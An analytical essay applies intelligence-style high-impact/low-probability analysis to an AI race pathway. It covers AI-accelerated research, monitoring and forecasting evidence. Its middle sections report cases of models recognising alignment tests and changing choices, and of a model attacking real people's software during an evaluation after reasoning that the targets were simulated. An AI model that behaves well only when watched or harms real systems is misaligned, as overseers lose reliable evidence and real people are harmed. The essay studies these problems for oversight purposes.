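The race pathway begins with AI doing most of a developer's research. In November 2026 METR published evidence about this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

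*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling in the pace of AI progress understates how much AI is helping researchers. Their work is only one input to progress, alongside computing power for training and for experiments. On simple assumptions, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace, and perhaps ten times as fast to sustain that pace as good ideas get harder to find. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calls these figures very uncertain.

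The finding makes the first step of the race pathway more plausible, but people would also see rapid progress if everything were going well. An analyst might give the finding a probability of 0.9 if the world is on the pathway and 0.5 if it isn't, which raises a 1% credence to 1.8%. The analyst could instead raise the first of the four probabilities in the chain from 0.5 to 0.7, which takes the estimate from 0.9% to about 1.3%. Doing both would count the same evidence twice.

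Anthropic had written its own signpost in advance. According to Cotra, its July 2026 safety policy sets a threshold that the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic first said that it might imminently meet the threshold, then said on 10 November that it had, based on expected rather than observed progress. Because the test accepts either kind of progress, people can disagree about whether it has been met. It is easier to hold someone to a numerical forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is well above that, though the bottom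 of its range is not.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This is weak evidence about the model's goals, with a likelihood ratio probably close to 1, because a capable and harmless model would also notice that it was being tested. But it weakens every other signpost that depends on tests.

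For example, suppose the signpost is "the model misbehaves in a test", again with probabilities of 0.8 on the pathway and 0.1 off it. If a model with unwanted goals recognises three-quarters of its tests and behaves well in those, while a harmless model behaves the same either way, the probability on the pathway falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Misbehaviour then raises a 1% credence to 2% instead of 7.5%, and a clean result lowers it to 0.9% instead of 0.2%. The better the model is at recognising tests, the weaker the evidence from a clean result. The same problem arises with any AI system or company that can affect a signpost and has a reason to. A developer that wants to avoid a threshold can choose a favourable measurement or keep the evidence private.

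The three-quarters figure is invented, and a model that notices a test may not change what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a more relevant figure from Anthropic's audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse. An analyst would need that estimate to correct the likelihood ratio.

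Awareness of a test can also make bad behaviour look innocent, if the model seems to have thought it was playing a game. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people's software during an AISI test. In replays, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The list of signposts should therefore include the misbehaviour regardless of how the model explains it. Analysts can also look for signs that are harder for a system to control, such as computing logs kept on separate machines.

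### What could stop the pathway

The sixth step of the CIA's method is to identify deflecting factors, which could prevent the outcome. One candidate is a delay in training Anthropic's next model. On 30 November, the company's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files anyone would need to run a copy. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

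*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from modelling by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, which thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, including most of the work that leads to those capabilities. The delay therefore matters less than its length suggests in a race pathway where the developers are a few weeks apart.

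The project's model gives more weight to a waiting period between training a new AI model and using it for AI research. Anthropic is trying 14 days, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
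| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

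Besides postponing dangerous capabilities, the training delay could also give researchers time to improve alignment. In the race pathway, better alignment would reduce the chance that systems acquire unwanted goals which the checks miss. If six weeks of work lowered that probability from 0.3 to 0.25, the illustrative estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.75%, even if the dangerous capabilities arrived no later. Nobody has shown that the work would have this effect, and Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

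A deflecting factor counts only if it changes what would otherwise have happened. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's passage on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. An analyst can address this doubt by giving the deflecting factor its own test. For the training delay, the test might be whether outside evaluators confirm by the end of January that security has improved and that the computing power didn't go to other capabilities work.

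### Who checks the list, and what happens next

The person who wrote the list of signposts should not be the only one who decides whether a signpost has appeared. The analysts of 1973 were free to keep asking for one more sign, and a developer has a commercial reason to do the same. An outside reviewer can provide a check, but the review may take months. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, 113 days later, which is a long delay when the leading American companies are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months apart.

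Events should therefore prompt reviews, in addition to those scheduled by date. In May 2026, AISI described how oversight of AI might weaken, and it then tracked the relevant properties each time it tested a new model before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that by December many of these properties were getting worse, some faster than AISI had expected. A list of signposts for the race pathway could work the same way. The entries here are illustrative.

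| Signpost | Who checks, and when | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer's progress reaches three times its 2024 rate | An outside evaluator, every quarter | The developer waits 60 days before using new models for research |
| Systems do unauthorised work after correction | Evaluators based at the company, before staff start using each new model | The developer stops using the model for research and informs the government |
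| A board cancels a safety review after a rival's release | The same evaluators, within a day of the decision | The government asks for the review to go ahead before anyone uses the model |
| A model recognises most of its tests | A government institute, before each release | Analysts lower the likelihood ratio of every signpost that relies on tests |

Actions that take more money or effort should require a higher credence, because a long list of signposts will produce false alarms. If ten independent signposts each have a 10% chance of appearing when the world is not on the pathway, the chance of at least one false alarm is 65%. When one signpost appears, the reviewers have to count the nine that did not appear as well. They also have to recalculate which signposts are worth watching after each review. Seeing shorter testing would raise a credence of 7.5% to nearly 10%, so a signpost that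 wasn't worth watching at 1% may be worth watching at 7.5%.

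## Evidence that the technique helps, and the objections to it

No published experiment appears to have tested high-impact/low-probability analysis itself. The evidence concerns structured techniques in general or other techniques from the same family, and little of it measures whether analysts foresaw events.

### What researchers have tested

Artner, Girven and Bruce took the closest look at finished intelligence papers in a pilot review for RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2017). They looked for signs of a structured technique in three small sets of papers.

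| Papers | Number read | Used or mentioned a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and DIA papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

The papers that used a technique considered a wider range of outcomes. Most of the others assumed that current trends would continue, a habit that high-impact/low-probability analysis is meant to break. But the authors chose whether to use a technique, and those who did were all writing about open questions, where several outcomes are worth discussing, while some of the others were writing about matters of fact. The reviewers judged the papers' quality themselves and did not check whether any paper turned out to be right.

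Artner and colleagues do not describe any of the 63 papers as a high-impact/low-probability analysis. The closest is a What If? exercise in which several agencies examined what might trigger a harmful event, who might be involved and how they might do it. The reviewers thought it was a strong warning, but it gave no probability, and one paper is too little evidence to judge the technique.

Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, evaluated twelve core techniques by reviewing existing research. It found moderate to strong evidence for three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and analysis of competing hypotheses. High-impact/low-probability analysis was not among them. Coulthart also found that working face to face made groups less creative, so in the CIA's fourth step, analysts should probably write down their own triggers before they meet to discuss them.

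Even the evidence for those three techniques is disputed. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which devil's advocacy sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports an experiment on analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The researchers randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to use the technique or to work however they liked. Each analyst estimated the probability that a detainee belonged to each of four tribes, given the size of each tribe and twelve clues. Those who used the technique were slightly less accurate.

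The scoring rule may partly explain the poor result, since it ignores evidence in favour of a hypothesis. A hypothesis with four pieces of strong support and one strong objection ranks below one with almost no support and one mild objection. High-impact/low-probability analysis has no such rule, so the result is not direct evidence against it. The result does show that official approval is a poor guide to whether a technique works. The CIA's primer calls analysis of competing hypotheses highly effective but, as Mandel and colleagues point out, cites no evidence for this.

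In a more recent study of rigour in general, *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) scored 105 reports by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces against American quality standards. The more rigorous reports were more often right about whether an event would happen, but rigour was only weakly related to how accurate their probabilities were. The course taught every trainee to use structured techniques, so the study cannot show how they would have done without them.

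### Three criticisms, and what defenders say

Critics of structured techniques point out that a method for correcting one bias can worsen the opposite bias. High-impact/low-probability analysis assumes that people take unlikely events too lightly, as the analysts of 1973 did. But Mandel and colleagues cite evidence that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts have been underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50%. Suppose events that analysts give a 10% chance happen 4% of the time. An exercise that makes those analysts dwell on exceptions might raise their estimate to 15%, which is further from the truth. Tetlock's scenario experiments found this kind of overestimation. As a precaution, analysts can record their credences before and after the exercise, so that readers can see how much it changed them.

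Another criticism is that every subjective step adds random error. The race pathway multiplies four estimated probabilities. If two analysts typically differ by a factor of 1.5 on each, for unrelated reasons, they will typically differ by a factor of about 2.25 on the product. Taking the geometric mean of nine independent analysts' answers would reduce the typical random error from a factor of 2.25 to about 1.3, but would not correct a mistake they all share. In practice, Mandel and colleagues cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts.

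Noise matters less when analysts are listing pathways. If two teams produce different lists, their manager can keep both, and the second may include something the first missed. Noise becomes a problem when a reader sees only one team's list and assumes it covers every possibility.

Critics also say that agencies adopted these techniques because they seemed sensible, without first testing them. This is true of high-impact/low-probability analysis, whose main support is a list of historical surprises. Nobody has counted how often analysts did a similar exercise and still missed what was coming, or wasted months on something that never happened.

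Defenders reply that the critics have mostly tested one technique, outside the setting it was made for. Borg (2022), in *Reduced analytic uncertainty through increased analytic rigour*, asked analysts about using several techniques together. They said this made their work more rigorous and improved their assessments of uncertainty, and that the effects lasted for years after their training. They also became more confident in their main judgements, which is an improvement only if the confidence was justified. Borg's evidence is self-reported and does not measure accuracy.

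Gustafson's *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* defends the techniques on different grounds, arguing that a commander who can see an assessment's assumptions and indicators can judge how robust it is. This seems the best argument for high-impact/low-probability analysis, because it holds even if the analyst is bad at prediction, as long as the analyst writes the assumptions and indicators down clearly. Several of the scenario papers in RAND's review did not explain how the scenarios were developed, and some described indicators too generally for anyone to watch for them.

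### How "unlikely" has fared for AI

The technique starts from a judgement that an event is unlikely, so it matters how good such judgements about AI have been. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) spent four months estimating the chances of various disasters and trying to persuade each other. Catastrophe again meant that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians.

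| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side persuaded the other much. The experts were not a neutral sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment, quoting the full report, on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Other skilled forecasters do not all agree with the superforecasters. According to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*,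 13 members of Samotsvety, another forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. That is much higher than the superforecasters' 2.13%, though the two figures are not directly comparable because a takeover need not kill anyone.

The institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's short-term questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. For this result and the results on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

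Anyone who had thought the two groups equally reliable about AI progress should now lean towards the experts. The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would raise the weight on the experts' forecast from 50% to about 79%. The other three results also favour the experts but can't be counted as separate evidence, since all four probably reflect the same surprise about how fast AI was improving.

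The forecasters also overestimated some kinds of progress. They expected direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, to grow much faster than it did. The median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes for 2024 and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A simple rule of predicting no change did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

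The error about mathematics makes it more plausible that AI will do most of a developer's research, which is how the race pathway begins. It is weak evidence about whether the systems would acquire unwanted goals or whether people could stop them. A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much the first step matters. Superforecasters who answered it had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. They raised this to 1% when told to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or would transform the world as profoundly. The experts raised their estimate from 2% to 6%.

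Even a superforecaster who became certain that such AI was coming would therefore still give only half the experts' original figure. Most of the disagreement is about what happens once powerful AI exists, which a mathematics contest can't settle. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' scores on the 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk, so we can't use short-term accuracy to decide whom to trust on the larger question.

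### Too many disasters and too many warnings

Analysts can imagine far more unlikely disasters than they have time to study. In *The Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal, Bobby W. (2019) warns that a "laundry list" of scenarios only confuses policymakers unless analysts have assessed how probable each one is and what would signal it.

For AI as a whole, a good reply is that people who consider AI catastrophe unlikely can still think it deserves more attention than it gets. The tournament's superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. When Hadshar and the institute asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 more researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

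This doesn't help an analyst choose among the many pathways within AI. Bobby W. suggests describing the conditions that would make an event possible, because the future rarely follows a neat chain of events and several pathways may lead to the same outcome. That conflicts with the CIA's instruction to make each pathway as precise as possible. A reasonable compromise is to write precise pathways and then look for what they share. The race and dependence pathways both include a period when the staff can no longer do without the AI systems. An analyst who watches for that covers both pathways, and probably some that nobody has written.

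People can also stop listening to repeated warnings. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, someone who warns of it every year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without it happening. By then the warnings will look foolish even if the 1% estimate was right. Artner and colleagues doubt that senior officials have the time or inclination to follow the reasoning behind several opposing outcomes if a paper offers no clear conclusion.

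Bobby W. recommends that analysts and policymakers review the signposts together from time to time so that they interpret events the same way. This gives them a reason to meet even when there is no new warning. A short note saying that none of the signposts has appeared, and that the estimate has fallen slightly, might also make the next warning more credible. Analysts would still have to tell policymakers at the outset that some events they call unlikely will happen.

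### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

If the stakes are large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any expense. Someone can invent a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance, claim that it would prevent a trillion future lives, and arrive at an expected loss of a thousand lives. If that doesn't persuade people, they can increase the expected loss by claiming that more future lives are at stake.

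Concern about AI catastrophe doesn't depend on this kind of argument if the tournament's forecasts are roughly right. The medians for 2100, 2.13% and 12%, are not tiny, and the victims would mostly be people who are alive now or soon will be. The objection is stronger against estimates for the next few years. Suppose a measure would halve the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 2030, and the same money could save 10,000 lives for certain. The measure saves more lives on average if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.0025%. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.01% is above that threshold, but the median was only 0.001% among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting other participants' answers.

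Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to choose between those figures. The institute also asked members of the public about extinction. According to another comment on the institute's announcement, people who answered in odds gave estimates a million times lower than those who answered in percentages, which is the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a hundred million. An institute employee expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, but even an effect a thousandth as large would change estimates by a factor of a thousand.

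The CIA's six steps don't depend on these numbers. But if someone uses the result to justify spending money, a fair precaution is to count only people alive today and check whether the measure would still be worthwhile if the probability were ten times lower. Cheap measures will often pass this test. A long halt to AI development might not, and its supporters would need better evidence for their probability estimate rather than a larger estimate of the stakes.

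### What a reviewer can check

Outcomes seldom settle disputes about the probability of rare events. Suppose an analyst makes 300 independent forecasts, each giving an event a 1% chance. If the analyst is right, about 3 of the events will happen. If the true rate is 3%, about 9 will. A reviewer who accepts the 1% estimate when five or fewer happen, and rejects it otherwise, will wrongly reject it about 8% of the time when the true rate is 1%, and wrongly accept it about 11% of the time when the true rate is 3%.

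No such set of forecasts exists for AI catastrophe. We can observe only one world, and forecasts of different AI disasters in it are far from independent. If an analyst gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, that outcome had a 99% chance if the forecast was right and a 97% chance if the true figure was 3%. The likelihood ratio is 1.02, so the analyst has learned almost nothing about which figure is right.

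A reviewer can still check the work itself, beginning with whether an outsider could apply the tests for the outcome and the signposts. Artner and colleagues also want analysts to explain how they built their scenarios and why they thought some causes more important than others. They add that a scenario paper has limited value if nobody returns to it, so a reviewer can ask for the dated versions and see whether the analysts changed the stated outcome or the signposts after events made them look wrong.

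If analysts assign probabilities, those for mutually exclusive outcomes should not add up to more than 100%. Analysts can build a track record within a year or two by making numerical forecasts about the signposts, which they can't do with forecasts about the catastrophe itself. A manager can also give the same outcome to two teams that don't talk to each other. If their pathways and signposts barely overlap, neither list is close to complete.

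Artner and colleagues suggest giving one group of analysts a technique and letting a control group work without it. To test high-impact/low-probability analysis this way, researchers could use past crises, with names and dates disguised so that nobody recognises them, and include cases in which the feared event never happened. They would then count how often each group listed the pathway that events followed, and how often it raised a false alarm.
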